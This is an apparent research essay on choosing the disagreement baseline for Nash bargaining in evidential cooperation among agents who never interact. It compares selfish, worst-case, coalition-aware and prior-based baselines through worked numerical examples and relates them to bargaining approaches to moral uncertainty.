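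Exact ties leave the selfish baseline undetermined, and near-ties make it unstable. Suppose Ben also has the option (−4, 6.01) alongside the original ones. It is worth 0.01 more to him than (0, 6), so a selfish Ben takes it, and the baseline moves from (6, 6) to (2, 6.01). The Nash solution then gives Ann 7.995 and Ben 12.005. If the new option were worth 5.99 to Ben, he would pass it over, and they would still get 10 each. A change of 0.02 in one option's value to Ben therefore lowers Ann's payoff by about 2. She would still lose about 2 if the option were worth only a millionth more to him than (0, 6).

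The Nash solution does not cause this problem. Treutlein points out that it changes continuously with the baseline, which makes it fairly robust to slight errors in specifying the problem. But this protects Ann only when her errors about baseline payoffs are slight, and here a slight error about Ben's tastes makes her estimate of her own baseline payoff wrong by 4. Agents who never interact are especially prone to such errors. Ann has to infer Ben's tastes without observing him, and she could hardly learn whether he prefers one project to another by a fraction of a per cent.

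She could average over the possibilities. If she thinks there is an even chance that Ben prefers the harmful option, the expected baseline is about (4,6) and her share is about 9. This removes the jump, because her share falls gradually as the harmful option becomes more likely. But both agents would have to use the same odds, even though Ben knows which option he prefers.

The jump also depends on Ben having two very different options that he likes almost equally. If he could instead choose any pair of payoffs on a circle of radius 6 centred on (0,0), a slight change in his tastes would move his choice only slightly. A selfish Ben would choose (0,6). If he came to value each unit of harm to Ann at a hundredth of a unit to himself, his new choice would lower her payoff by only 0.06. The objection therefore matters less when agents divide resources finely among many goals than when they choose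 between a few large projects.

Even without a jump, the baseline with independent agents rewards harmful tastes, because whatever lowers Ann's baseline payoff raises Ben's share. Ben gains 0.01 from his liking for the option (−4, 6.01) if he acts on it, and about 2 if he agrees not to. If he instead likes the music that Ann enjoys, his share falls from 10 to 9. This happens even if Ben intends no harm. Whether an agent should deliberately make its no-deal behaviour worse is a separate question, but a civilisation that could shape its descendants' values would have a reason to give them tastes that are harmful to others. Since distant agents act on predictions, it would be enough for others to expect such tastes.

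This result is defensible. If Ben really would take the harmful option, Ann would get 2 without a deal, so a deal that gives her 7.995 is a large improvement. People sometimes pay a neighbour to give up a noisy hobby without regarding the payment as a reward for malice. The amount Ben gets is harder to defend. Switching from the harmful option to (0,6) would lower his payoff by only 0.01, yet under this baseline he gets about 2 more than he would if he preferred (0,6) by the same margin.

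The non-existence baseline avoids both problems. With the harmful option available, the baseline is (6, 6.01) and the split is 9.995 and 10.005. The most Ben can produce for himself changes gradually with his tastes, even when his best option changes abruptly, and that option's effect on Ann no longer counts. However, this baseline requires putting a value on an empty universe, and it may be unattainable.

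### Values that do not add up

If the agents' values aren't additive, "what Ann would do if she ignored Ben" may not specify any action. Suppose that Ann and Ben each care about average welfare across both universes, but measure welfare differently. Each can create a population of one billion or three billion. By Ann's measure, her own people have a welfare of 8 if there are few of them and 6 if there are many, while Ben's people always have 3. By Ben's measure, his own people have 10 if there are few of them and 6 if there are many, while Ann's people always have 1. The table gives the resulting averages, first by Ann's measure and then by Ben's.

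| | Ben creates one billion | Ben creates three billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ann creates one billion | (5.5, 5.5) | (4.25, 4.75) |
| Ann creates three billion | (5.25, 3.25) | (4.5, 3.5) |

If Ben creates a small population, Ann does best with a small one. If he creates a large population, it lowers the average by her measure, and she does better to dilute it with more people of her own. The same is true for Ben, so there are two equilibria in which neither randomises, one with two small populations and one with two large ones. Their baseline payoffs are equal in the first, but in the second Ann's is 1 higher than Ben's, which would be worth half a unit to her on a straight frontier.

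Both agents prefer the equilibrium with small populations, which makes it the obvious choice, but neither should create a small population unless it expects the other to do the same. They would have to coordinate on that expectation, without contact, before they had a baseline.

Selfish play can have several equilibria, none of which is better for both agents than the others. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 6 from serving their own values and can give up 2 of that to preserve a copy of a mathematical library. Each gains 5 if at least one copy survives anywhere, and a second copy adds nothing. Each therefore does better to preserve a copy only if the other won't. In two equilibria, one agent preserves the library and gets 9 while the other gets 11. In a third, each preserves it with probability 0.6 and expects 9. On a straight frontier, Ann's share of the eventual deal would be 2 units higher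 if the baseline had Ben preserve the library than if it had her do so. Each agent would prefer the baseline in which the other preserves it, so they would have to bargain over the baseline before they could bargain over the deal.

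## Should the baseline be the worst the others might do?

The worst-case baseline consists of the payoffs the agents can guarantee themselves. Working it out requires only a list of what the others could do, whereas the selfish baseline requires knowing what they would want to do. To find its guaranteed payoff, an agent works out what it would get from each of its options, including mixtures of them, if the others did their worst, and picks the option that gives it the most. Game theorists call this payoff the maximin payoff or security value.

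When values are additive, an agent's guaranteed payoff is the most it can contribute to itself plus the least that each other agent can contribute to it. Ann can give herself up to 6 and Ben can take away up to 2, so she is guaranteed 4. Ben can give himself up to 6 and Ann can take away up to 5, so he is guaranteed 1. With (4, 1) as the baseline, the Nash solution gives Ann (20 + 4 − 1)/2 = 11.5 and Ben 8.5.

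### The case for the guarantee

Ann can calculate her guaranteed payoff without predicting what Ben will do, which removes several difficulties with the selfish baseline. When the two agents care about average welfare, selfish play has two equilibria with different payoffs. The worst-case baseline is (4.5, 3.5), because Ann can guarantee herself 4.5 by creating a large population and Ben can guarantee himself 3.5 in the same way, so nobody has to choose between equilibria. In the library example, each agent can guarantee itself 9 by preserving a copy. Near-ties between Ben's options don't cause problems either, because Ann's guaranteed payoff doesn't depend on which option he prefers. If Ben has the option (−4, 6.01), her guaranteed payoff is 2, and it would still be 2 if he valued that option at 5.99 and so didn't want to take it.

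*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) uses the pair of guaranteed payoffs as the disagreement point because no rational player would agree to less. The same limit applies to Ann and Ben. Ann gets at least 4 by serving her own values, whatever she believes about Ben, so no dependency equilibrium can give her less. Conversely, any feasible outcome that gives Ann at least 4 and Ben at least 1 can be a dependency equilibrium, for the same reason that (5,15) can.

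Ann still has to know what Ben is capable of. This may be harder to judge than what he would ordinarily do, since the worst thing a distant civilisation could do might depend on technology she has never imagined. A strict worst case also ignores probabilities, so if she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Ben could make her worse off by 100, the baseline includes the full loss of 100.

### Harm that nobody would choose

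Ben's hostile option gives him 3 less than serving his own values, so he would never take it if he were selfish. He also wouldn't take it if he picked his no-deal action strategically, as the threat point assumes, because it lowers his own baseline by more than it lowers Ann's. But under the worst-case baseline, having the option gets him 8.5 instead of 7.5, because the baseline would be (6,1) without it.

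The calculation leaves out the harm an attack would do to the attacker. Suppose Ben could also choose (−100, −1000), wrecking his own universe to do something that Ann abhors. Her guaranteed payoff would drop to −94, and the Nash solution would be (0,16), with both agents working entirely for Ben's values. Ann would have got 6 if they had ignored each other. A civilisation could therefore gain a great deal under this baseline by building a weapon that it had strong reasons never to use.

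The two guaranteed payoffs also come from different situations. Ann gets 4 if Ben attacks while she looks after herself, and Ben gets 1 if Ann attacks while he looks after himself. If both looked after themselves they would get (6,6), and if both attacked they would get (3,−2).

In the games that Munoz de Cote and Littman study, the same players meet repeatedly, and each keeps to the arrangement because the other could attack in a later round to punish a breach. Treutlein, by contrast, models ECL as a single decision. Ben will never see Ann break a deal and has no later round in which to punish her, so he could attack only because he predicted a breach.

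A rule from *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) would exclude such attacks: "Do not harm yourself for the sake of harming the other." In one of the paper's games, players can guarantee themselves nothing against an opponent who might do anything, but 100 each if they make an agreement and follow this rule. For Ann and Ben, however, the rule gives the selfish baseline again. It removes their hostile options, which would leave Ann worse off by 1 and Ben by 3, and the worst that either can then do to the other is to contribute nothing.

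### A floor or a starting point?

If no rational agent accepts less than its guaranteed payoff, that payoff is a floor under any deal, but this gives the agents no reason to measure their gains from it. Suppose Ann and Ben measure their gains from the selfish baseline, (6,6), and use (4,1) only as a floor. They still get 10 each, because both are well above the floor. Measuring their gains from (4,1) instead would move 1.5 units from Ben to Ann. The floor can never affect a deal that starts from the selfish baseline, since an agent in a selfish equilibrium always gets at least what it can guarantee.

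Binmore and colleagues drew the same distinction for outside options. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, build it into an extension of Nash's theory by separating what an agent gets when no group has formed from what it gets by going off on its own. Their rule subtracts the first amount from each agent's payoff, then multiplies the results together. The second amount, if it differs, only rules out deals that would give the agent less. Ann's baseline could naturally reflect what she expects without a deal, and her floor what she would still get if she had badly misjudged Ben. If she were very cautious, she would then refuse risky deals, but she would not make concessions to Ben for restraint that requires no sacrifice from him.

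### How two agents can leave a third worse off

In the cases so far, an agent has done worse than the selfish baseline only when someone attacked it. Treutlein shows that with three agents, one can lose heavily even though nobody intends to harm it.

In Treutlein's example, agents 1 and 2 can each pursue either their own goals or a goal they share. Agent 3 happens to benefit when they pursue their own goals and gets nothing when they pursue the shared one. The table shows what each option contributes to agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

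| | Own goals | Shared goal | Three-way compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (5,0,5) | (4,4,0) | (3,3,6) |
| Agent 2 | (0,5,5) | (4,4,0) | (3,3,6) |

Agent 3 can serve itself, which contributes (0,0,5). Its other options contribute nothing to anyone.

If all three are selfish, they get (5,5,15). Agent 3 produces 5 for itself and receives another 5 from each of the others as a side effect. All three can do better if agents 1 and 2 both choose the three-way compromise while agent 3 serves itself, which gives (6,6,17). That is also the Nash solution computed from the selfish baseline.

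But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each if both pursue the shared goal. They need nothing from agent 3, which cannot harm them. Agent 3 then gets only the 5 it produces for itself, 10 less than under selfish play.

Every other deal that respects the selfish baseline has the same problem. Agents 1 and 2 can both get 8 only by putting everything into the shared goal, which leaves agent 3 with 5, so (8,8,15) is impossible. Treating agents 1 and 2 unequally doesn't help. If agent 3 gets at least 15, the other two can get at most 12⅔ between them. Each insists on at least its selfish payoff of 5, so neither can get more than 7⅔, and both would gain by breaking away.

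In game theory, the core is the set of deals that are safe from such breakaways, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by leaving and acting on its own. In this example the core is empty if each group expects the agents outside it to be selfish. Agent 3 rejects anything below 15, and agents 1 and 2 break away from any deal that gives agent 3 at least 15 and each of them at least 5. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against the selfish baseline.

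Agents 1 and 2 need no more contact to break away and make a deal between themselves than to join a deal among all three. Each has to expect that the other, reasoning similarly, will also prefer the smaller deal. Treutlein warns that if agents can't rely on a deal among everyone, they also have to work out which groups will form, which is difficult.

### A baseline that allows for breakaway groups

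An agent's payoff from refusing a deal depends on how the others then organise themselves. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas, 2026) contrasts two traditional assumptions, that the outsiders all act separately and that they form a single group. In Treutlein's example, agent 3 expects 15 if the others act separately and 5 if they form a single group. Lekeas instead gives each group probabilistic beliefs about how the outsiders will divide up, and finds conditions on those beliefs under which the core is not empty. Agents in separate universes could only have beliefs of this kind, since they will never observe which groups formed.

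Treutlein proposes a cautious baseline. Each agent assumes that the others form whatever groups they like and that each group acts efficiently, meaning it could not make one member better off without making another worse off. The agent's baseline is the best payoff it can get against the least favourable behaviour of this kind. It doesn't have to allow for threats, because a group that makes its own members worse off to attack outsiders is not acting efficiently.

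The baseline for agent j is the most it can contribute to itself plus the sum of A(i,j) over all the other agents, where A(i,j) is the least that agent i would contribute to agent j as a member of any efficient group. In the example, agents 1 and 2 would each contribute 0 to agent 3 if they pursued their shared goal, so agent 3's baseline is the 5 it can contribute to itself. Agent 1 can also produce 5 for itself and receives nothing from a selfish agent 2 or from agent 3. The same is true for agent 2 with the roles reversed, so the baseline is (5,5,5).

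The guaranteed payoffs in this example are also (5,5,5), because nobody can do anything worse to agent 3 than ignore it. The two baselines differ once someone has a hostile option. Suppose agent 1 could also choose (2,0,−20). Agent 3's guaranteed payoff would fall to −15, but its baseline under Treutlein's proposal would stay at 5, since no efficient group would include that choice. For Ann and Ben, the proposal gives (6,6). With two agents and additive values, it matches the selfish baseline, except that it breaks any tie between an agent's selfish options against the other agent.

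Agent 3 could object that the proposal cuts its baseline from 15 to 5 because of something the others would do only by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution computed from (5,5,5) is (7,7,11), so Agent 3 would get 4 units less than if nobody cooperated, even though the point of the scheme was that everyone would gain.

Agent 3 could also object that the baseline is too pessimistic. If all three agents reason alike, agent 3's refusal might be evidence that the others will refuse too, in which case it would get 15. No combination of actions produces the baseline of (5,5,5), because agent 3 gets at least 10 whenever the other two get only 5 each. With more agents, the proposal may also assume groups that could not all exist at once, since it finds the least favourable group for each of the others separately.

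Agents 1 and 2 could reply that agent 3 has nothing to offer them. The 10 units it received from them were a side effect of choices they made for their own reasons, like the music Ann enjoyed in Ben's universe. No choice by agent 3 affects them, so evidence about what it will do gives them no reason to include it. This reply is weaker if agents 1 and 2 might themselves benefit from agents elsewhere whom they can't affect. Their decision to drop a partner they don't need would then be evidence that those agents will drop them.

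### Why a stable deal exists

Treutlein's proposal rests on a theorem that the core always contains at least one deal if values are additive and each group expects the outsiders to act in whichever efficient way is worst for the group.

The proof uses a result Herbert Scarf published in 1967, and the case of three agents and three possible pairs shows the main idea. Suppose every pair could secure a given list of payoffs for its members by leaving. A deal among all three would be at risk of breaking up if it could not match that list. But each agent could split its effort equally between what it would have done in one of its pairs and in the other.

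Agent 1 then gets half of what it would have received in its pair with agent 2 and half of what it would have received with agent 3. While agents 2 and 3 act as they would in their own pair, agent 1 gets at least the worst-case amount it had already allowed for as an outsider. Its total is therefore at least its payoff on the list, and the same is true of the other two agents. Scarf's result extends this reasoning to all the ways groups can overlap, and shows that a stable deal exists whenever everyone together can match what the groups could secure separately.

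The averaging works only because values are additive, meaning that agent 2's contribution to agent 1 is the same whatever agent 3 does. Otherwise, half of one plan combined with half of another might be worth much less than the average of the two. In games without additive values the core can be empty, and Treutlein leaves open what happens in ECL if some agents have non-additive values.

The selfish baseline violates the proof's requirement that every member of an efficient group contribute at least as much to outsiders as those outsiders assumed. If agent 3 expects selfish play, it assumes agent 1 will contribute 5, but agent 1 contributes 0 when it joins agent 2.

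### Finding the stable deal

A stable deal exists, but the Nash solution computed from Treutlein's baseline may not be stable. At (7,7,11), agents 1 and 2 could get 8 each by leaving. The only stable deal that treats those two agents alike is (8,8,5). The Nash solution cannot select that deal from the baseline (5,5,5), because agent 3 would gain nothing and the product of the gains would be zero.

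Another of Treutlein's examples has the same problem. Two agents can help each other and a third, which can do little for them in return. The selfish baseline and Treutlein's proposed baseline are both (3,3,3), and the Nash solution is about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). The third agent gets the most despite contributing the least, and the other two could get 5 each without it. The deal (5,5,3) is stable, but again the third agent gains nothing from it. So the proposed baseline does not produce a stable solution in either example, although Treutlein suggests it as one that "leads to a stable bargaining solution".

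Treutlein also observes that if the baseline is in the core, the Nash solution will be too, because it leaves nobody below the baseline. But no deal in the core can be improved for everyone at once, so choosing such a baseline would amount to choosing the deal, and applying the bargaining rule would change little or nothing.

Ray and Vohra use what a breakaway group could get on its own only to rule out deals that the group would leave, and never subtract it from the members' payoffs. The Nash rule then selects one of the remaining deals. In their example, three agents can divide 1 unit, agents 1 and 2 could have 0.8 by themselves, and everyone's disagreement payoff is 0. Without the breakaway option, each agent would get a third. If the pair could leave with any division of the 0.8, the Nash rule would select (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Subtracting 0.4 from the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 before applying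 the rule would instead give them about 0.47 each and leave agent 3 with about 0.07.

Ray and Vohra then argue that a breakaway pair would have to bargain too, and would settle on 0.4 each. To stop it from forming, the larger group need only give one of the two agents 0.4, since that agent would then gain nothing by leaving. The solutions are therefore (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which treat two identical agents differently. Agents who never meet would have no way to agree on which of the two to favour.

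The case against subtraction depends on one new axiom. If a rule chooses one of two possible deals, neither of which any group would leave, the axiom requires it to choose the same deal after at least one enlargement of everyone's payoffs in both deals, with the groups' alternatives unchanged. Take the deals (3,3,1) and (2,2,4), and a rule that maximises the product of payoffs after subtracting 1 from those of agents 1 and 2 to reflect what they could get together. The product is 4 for both deals, so the rule accepts either. If all payoffs double, the products become 50 and 72, and the rule no longer accepts the first deal. Every other enlargement also makes the second deal's product larger, so the rule violates the axiom. Someone who thinks a good alternative should strengthen its owners' claims could reject the axiom, since it seems reasonable for a fixed alternative to count for less as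 the stakes grow.

If group options serve as constraints, each agent also needs a separate starting point. In Treutlein's three-agent example, the selfish baseline cannot be that starting point, because no deal both gives everyone at least their selfish payoff and keeps agents 1 and 2 from leaving.

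## Should the baseline come from a prior over possible partners?

The selfish and worst-case baselines require Ann to know what Ben wants or what he can do. Agents who will never observe each other have only beliefs about who else exists, so they could derive the baseline from those beliefs. Under this prior-based baseline, each agent's no-deal payoff is what it would expect if its partner were a random member of some population who behaved as such agents ordinarily do.

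Suppose half of all civilisations fill their universes with music that is worth 2 to Ann and −2 to Ben, and the other half do nothing that matters to either of them. The average stranger contributes 1 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Ann and Ben can each produce 6 for themselves, so adding the average stranger's contribution gives a baseline of (7,5), and the Nash solution gives Ann 11 and Ben 9. Ann gets more than the 10 she would get from the selfish baseline because the population happens to suit her tastes.

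Ben's tastes now have little effect. Under the selfish baseline, Ann's share fell from 10 to 7.995 when Ben slightly preferred the harmful option (−4, 6.01). With the same preference, the prior-based baseline moves only to (7, 5.01), because Ann's no-deal payoff depends on strangers rather than on Ben. Her share is then 10.995.

But Ann knows Ben's options and uses them to work out the possible deals. She ignores that knowledge only when she sets the baseline, and this can rule out worthwhile deals. If the average stranger's music were worth 9 to Ann and did not affect Ben, the baseline would be (15,6), which no combination of their actions can match. Ann would turn down a deal that gave each of them 10, even though she cannot replace Ben with a stranger and would get only 6 if they ignored each other.

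### When the partner really is unknown

The objection disappears if Ann does not know who her partner is, because her beliefs then determine both the baseline and the possible deals. Treutlein models this case by giving each agent a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. With additive values and n agents, an agent of type t expects a payoff of

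u(t,t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) u(s,t).

Here u(s,t) is what an agent of type s contributes to an agent of type t, and p(s | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent being of type s. The sum runs over all types. The first term is what the agent does for itself, and the second is what it expects from everyone else. If every type serves its own values, the formula gives the baseline. Ann has one partner, so her baseline is 6 + (½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 7. With very many agents, an agent's baseline depends almost entirely on which types it thinks the others are.

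In this model, then, the prior-based baseline is the same as the selfish baseline for agents who don't know one another's values. The two differ only if agents know one another's values and choose to disregard that knowledge.

The deal also has to be a plan that assigns a single action to each type, because Ann never learns her partner's type and so can't do one thing for Ben and another for a music-maker. Even people who will eventually learn each other's types do badly if they settle each case separately. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) shows this with a laptop maker and a chip supplier. The profit they will share is $9 million, $12 million or $15 million, depending on whether the chip and the other components are old or new. Each firm knows only whether its own part is old or new, and thinks the other's is equally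 likely to be either.

The supplier dislikes risk, and the Nash solution for each separate case gives it a third of the profit. A supplier with a new chip would therefore get $4 million or $5 million, depending on the laptop maker's components. A fixed $4.5 million would cost the laptop maker the same on average and spare the supplier the risk.

### Weighting the types

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended the Nash solution to such problems in 1972. Their rule raises each type's gain over its baseline to the power of that type's prior probability, and then maximises the product. The weights keep arbitrary divisions into types from changing the result. If we split Ann's type into Anns born on even days and Anns born on odd days, each new type gets half the weight, so her share stays at 11. Without the weights, her gain would enter the product twice and her share would rise to about 12.3.

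Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule for two players. Treutlein applies it to any number and expects the derivation to carry over, but does not prove it. Roger Myerson published a rival rule in 1984. In the chip example, Harsanyi and Selten's rule pays the supplier $4 million whichever chip it has, while Myerson's pays $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one. De Clippel and colleagues study games in which both sides make proposals and then decide whether to insist on them. Under fairly mild conditions, if the outcomes of these games approach an efficient outcome as the risk of breakdown from insisting shrinks, that efficient outcome is a Myerson solution. This result supports Myerson's rule for people who can make proposals, but it assumes that types become public by the time the contract takes effect, which never happens between sealed universes.

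Under Harsanyi and Selten's rule, agents whose values are common benefit from both a higher baseline and a larger weight. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types divide resources between their goals with diminishing returns, and three quarters of all agents belong to one type. On a scale where 1 is what a type would get if everyone served it, the selfish baseline is 0.75 for the common type and 0.25 for the rare one. The weighted solution gives the common type about 0.92 and the rare type about 0.39. Equal weights would give them about 0.88 and 0.48, so most of the common type's advantage comes from the baseline.

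An equal split would give both types about 0.71, which is less than agents of the common type would get by ignoring the deal and serving themselves. Any deal they have reason to join must therefore leave them ahead of the rare type. The rare type could still complain that it starts behind only because few agents share its values. The common type's extra weight is easier to dispute, since both types gain without it. Treutlein defends it by arguing that a more probable type can expect to occupy more universes, but allows that other ideas of fairness might lead to other weights.

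### Before or after an agent learns its type

The baseline of (7,5) assumes that Ann and Ben already know their own values. Suppose instead that they choose a plan before they know, when each is equally likely to turn out to be Ann or Ben. Both then want the plan with the highest average payoff, so they have nothing to bargain over and don't need a baseline.

However, this does not settle the split. Maximising the average is the same as maximising the unweighted sum, so every point between (15,5) and (5,15) is tied. Rescaling either agent's payoffs would also change the answer. The Nash solution does not depend on the payoff scales, but only because it treats Ann and Ben as separate parties who know what they want.

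An agent's type may also be evidence about other agents. Suppose Ann's love of music leads her to think that three quarters of strangers make music, while Ben's dislike of it doesn't change his estimate. Her baseline rises from 7 to 7.5, and her share of the deal rises from 11 to 11.25. If she did not treat her own tastes as evidence, she would still claim 11.

In a small population, an agent that counts itself will expect a different mix of types than an outsider would. Suppose there are three agents, each equally likely to be either of two types. An outsider expects 1.5 agents of each type. An agent that knows its own type expects two of that type, including itself, and one of the other.

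Agents who expect others to share their values have higher baselines and less to gain from trade. Treutlein considers two equally common types whose returns diminish as in the example above. If each agent thinks half of the others share its values, its baseline is 0.5 and the deal gives it 0.71, a gain of 41 per cent. If it thinks three quarters do, its baseline is 0.75 and the deal gives it 0.79, a gain of only 5 per cent. The gain falls by a smaller proportion if returns diminish faster. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, Treutlein's formula gives gains of 93 and 30 per cent in these two cases.

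Treutlein calculates payoffs after agents learn their types, partly so that different types can hold different beliefs. It is still disputed whether an agent should in principle treat its own type as evidence.

### What fails without a common prior

These calculations assume a common prior, a single probability distribution over types that everyone starts from and knows that everyone else starts from. Ann can then work out what Ben believes by updating the shared distribution on his type instead of her own. This allows each agent's baseline to depend on that agent's own beliefs while both agents can still calculate the same pair of payoffs.

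Suppose Ann thinks the average stranger contributes 1 to her and −1 to Ben, while Ben thinks they contribute −1 to Ann and 1 to him. If each knows the other's beliefs, each has a baseline of 7 by their own beliefs, so they get 10 each. If each instead applies their own beliefs to both of them, Ann calculates a baseline of 7 for herself and 5 for Ben, and expects to get 11. Ben calculates 5 for Ann and 7 for himself, and also expects 11, but they have only 20 to divide.

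Some combinations of beliefs could not come from any common prior, even if agents interpret the evidence of their own types differently. For example, if we add a third type, Cora, Anns might think Bens are twice as common as Coras, Bens might think Coras are twice as common as Anns, and Coras might think Anns are twice as common as Bens. Under a common prior, Anns and Bens would assign the same prior probability to an Ann-Ben pair, and likewise for the other pairs, so the three ratios would have to multiply to 1. Here they multiply to 8, so no common prior fits these beliefs and Harsanyi and Selten's rule has no weights to use.

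People who can talk to each other have ways to deal with this. De Clippel and colleagues report that their results extend to bargainers with different priors. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo apply the Nash solution in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* to experts who start from different priors, see the same public data and then bargain over which treatment to use. But Ann and Ben have no shared data and cannot tell each other what they believe. Treutlein calls the common prior unrealistic for ECL among humans and warns that dropping it could "completely break the analysis".

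### Which population, and can anyone manipulate it?

The choice of population affects the split as much as the beliefs do. Averaging strangers' conduct over all civilisations gives a split of 11 and 9. If the population includes only the music-makers, the baseline is (8,4) and the split is 12 and 8. If it includes only the others, the baseline is (6,6) and the split is equal. Ann and Ben would therefore favour different populations.

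Treutlein's model suggests restricting the population to agents whose choices depend on Ann's, since only they can affect the bargain. Agents who would act the same way whatever she did add the same amount to her payoff with or without a deal, so their contributions cancel when she measures her gains. An agent that doubts whether some type contains such cooperators should give that type less weight. The restriction does not identify the cooperators, and Treutlein leaves open how similar their reasoning must be, how their values are distributed, and whether humans could find out or only superintelligent AI systems.

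A single agent can hardly shift the average of any population. If only Ben's civilisation, out of a million, comes to prefer an option that takes 4 from its partner, the average contribution to Ann falls by 0.000004. Ben therefore gains almost nothing by making his default conduct worse, whereas under the selfish baseline he gains about 2.

This protection is weaker among agents who reason alike, and ECL only works among such agents. If Ben's decision to cultivate a harmful taste is evidence that a tenth of the population is doing the same, the average falls by 0.4 and Ann's share by 0.2. But some of those agents' partners would resemble Ben. If the new tastes lower his baseline as much as Ann's, the difference between the baselines doesn't change, and neither does the split.

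### The same problem within one person

A similar difficulty arises in work on moral uncertainty, which asks how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the theories as parties to a bargain. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it (the probability the person assigns to its being true) and maximise the product. This has the same form as Harsanyi and Selten's rule, with credences in place of population shares.

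Moral theories, like agents in sealed universes, don't negotiate with each other, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. They propose choosing whichever baseline makes the bargaining method give sensible advice. Their candidates include the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery that selects which theory to follow, with each theory's probability equal to the person's credence in it.

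One of their examples shows how an option that nobody wants can distort the result. A grant-maker is torn between a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do. The four proposals have these values under the two theories:

| | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
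| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker finds the theories equally likely. If the baseline is each theory's worst result among the first three proposals, it is (10,0), and the Nash solution is to fund disease eradication. Including the rat experiments lowers the baseline to (−50,0) and changes the solution to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to prefer baselines that such options cannot change. Options like the rat experiments would not change a baseline built from what agents ordinarily do, provided that agents don't ordinarily choose them.

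The baseline can outweigh the credences. Suppose a person has 99 per cent credence in one theory and 1 per cent in another, and must choose between two options, or a lottery over them. Each theory assigns 1 to the option it favours and 0 to the other. If the baseline is −200 for the more credible theory and 0 for the other, the Nash solution is the option the 1 per cent theory favours. The more credible theory is so far above its baseline under either option that one more unit barely changes the product. Similarly, agents with common values would lose their advantage if the baseline were bad enough for them.

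In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than choosing the option with the highest expected value across theories. The version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which is better.

An obvious default for a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right is to divide the budget among the theories in proportion to the donor's credence in each, then spend each share as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining approach from the intuition behind this practice. In one of their cases, a donor is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. The default would split the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, whose effects would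 cancel out. A deal to fund malaria nets instead would be better than this default according to both theories.

Deals are harder to find when the parties' projects don't conflict. In a discussion of John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), a researcher whose team had built a tool to simulate bargaining between worldviews said they first used budget shares as the default. Each worldview usually had projects that suited it well, so any change to the default left someone worse off. Using a neutral zero instead made compromises possible, but many worldviews would have done better with their own shares.

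For example, two worldviews might have £100 each. A pound spent on the first worldview's favourite project is worth 1 to that worldview and 0.6 to the second. A pound spent on the second's favourite is worth 1 to the second and nothing to the first. If each funds its own favourite, the first gets 100 and the second gets 160. Moving money in either direction makes one of them worse off, so no deal is possible from that baseline. If the baseline is instead zero for both, the Nash solution puts all £200 into the first project. The first worldview then gets 200 and the second gets 120, which is 40 less than it gets when each funds its own favourite.

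A donor can at least use spending nothing as the zero point, but Ann has no equivalent because none of her four options is to do nothing.

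## Does it pay to make one's no-deal behaviour worse for the other side?

Ann's share of the deal rises when Ben's baseline falls, so she could gain by choosing her no-deal action for the harm it does to him. The selfish baseline rules this out because it assumes that each agent would serve its own values without a deal. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) dropped that assumption and extended the earlier theory to situations where the parties can threaten each other.

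### The threat game

Nash's game has two stages. First, each side commits to an action it will take if they fail to agree, and the two actions together set the disagreement point. The sides then divide the gains from that point by the Nash bargaining solution. Both know this rule in advance, so each picks the no-deal action that will bring it the best deal. At the threat point, neither side could get a better deal by switching its no-deal action. Treutlein notes that Nash proved such a point exists and is unique for two players, and expects existence to carry over to ECL, though there may be several such points with more players.

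On the middle stretch of the frontier, Ann gets (20 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so she wants d₁ − d₂, her baseline payoff minus Ben's, to be as large as possible, and Ben wants it to be as small as possible. Because their contributions to the baseline payoffs add, each can compare options without knowing the other's choice. The table shows each option's contribution to Ann's baseline payoff minus its contribution to Ben's.

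| | Serve own values | Compromise | Serve the other's values | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's options | 6 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Ben's options | −6 | 0 | 10 | −5 |

If Ann picks her hostile option and Ben serves his own values, the baseline is (5,−5) + (0,6) = (5,1), and the deal gives Ann 12 and Ben 8.

Ann's hostile action would lower her own payoff by 1 and Ben's by 5. This would shift the difference between their no-deal payoffs by 4 in her favour and raise her share by 2. Ben's hostile action would lower his payoff by 3 and Ann's by only 2, so committing to it would reduce his share from 8 to 7.5. Where the agents' payoffs trade one for one, a hostile action helps the agent who takes it only if it hurts the other side more than it hurts them. Ben won everything with his weapon under the worst-case baseline, but it would not help him here because using it would lower his payoff by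 1,000 and Ann's by only 100.

An agent's ability to threaten can also differ from its ability to protect itself. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and they can pay each other afterwards. The first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2,1) | (−1,−2) |
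| Bottom | (−2,−1) | (1,2) |

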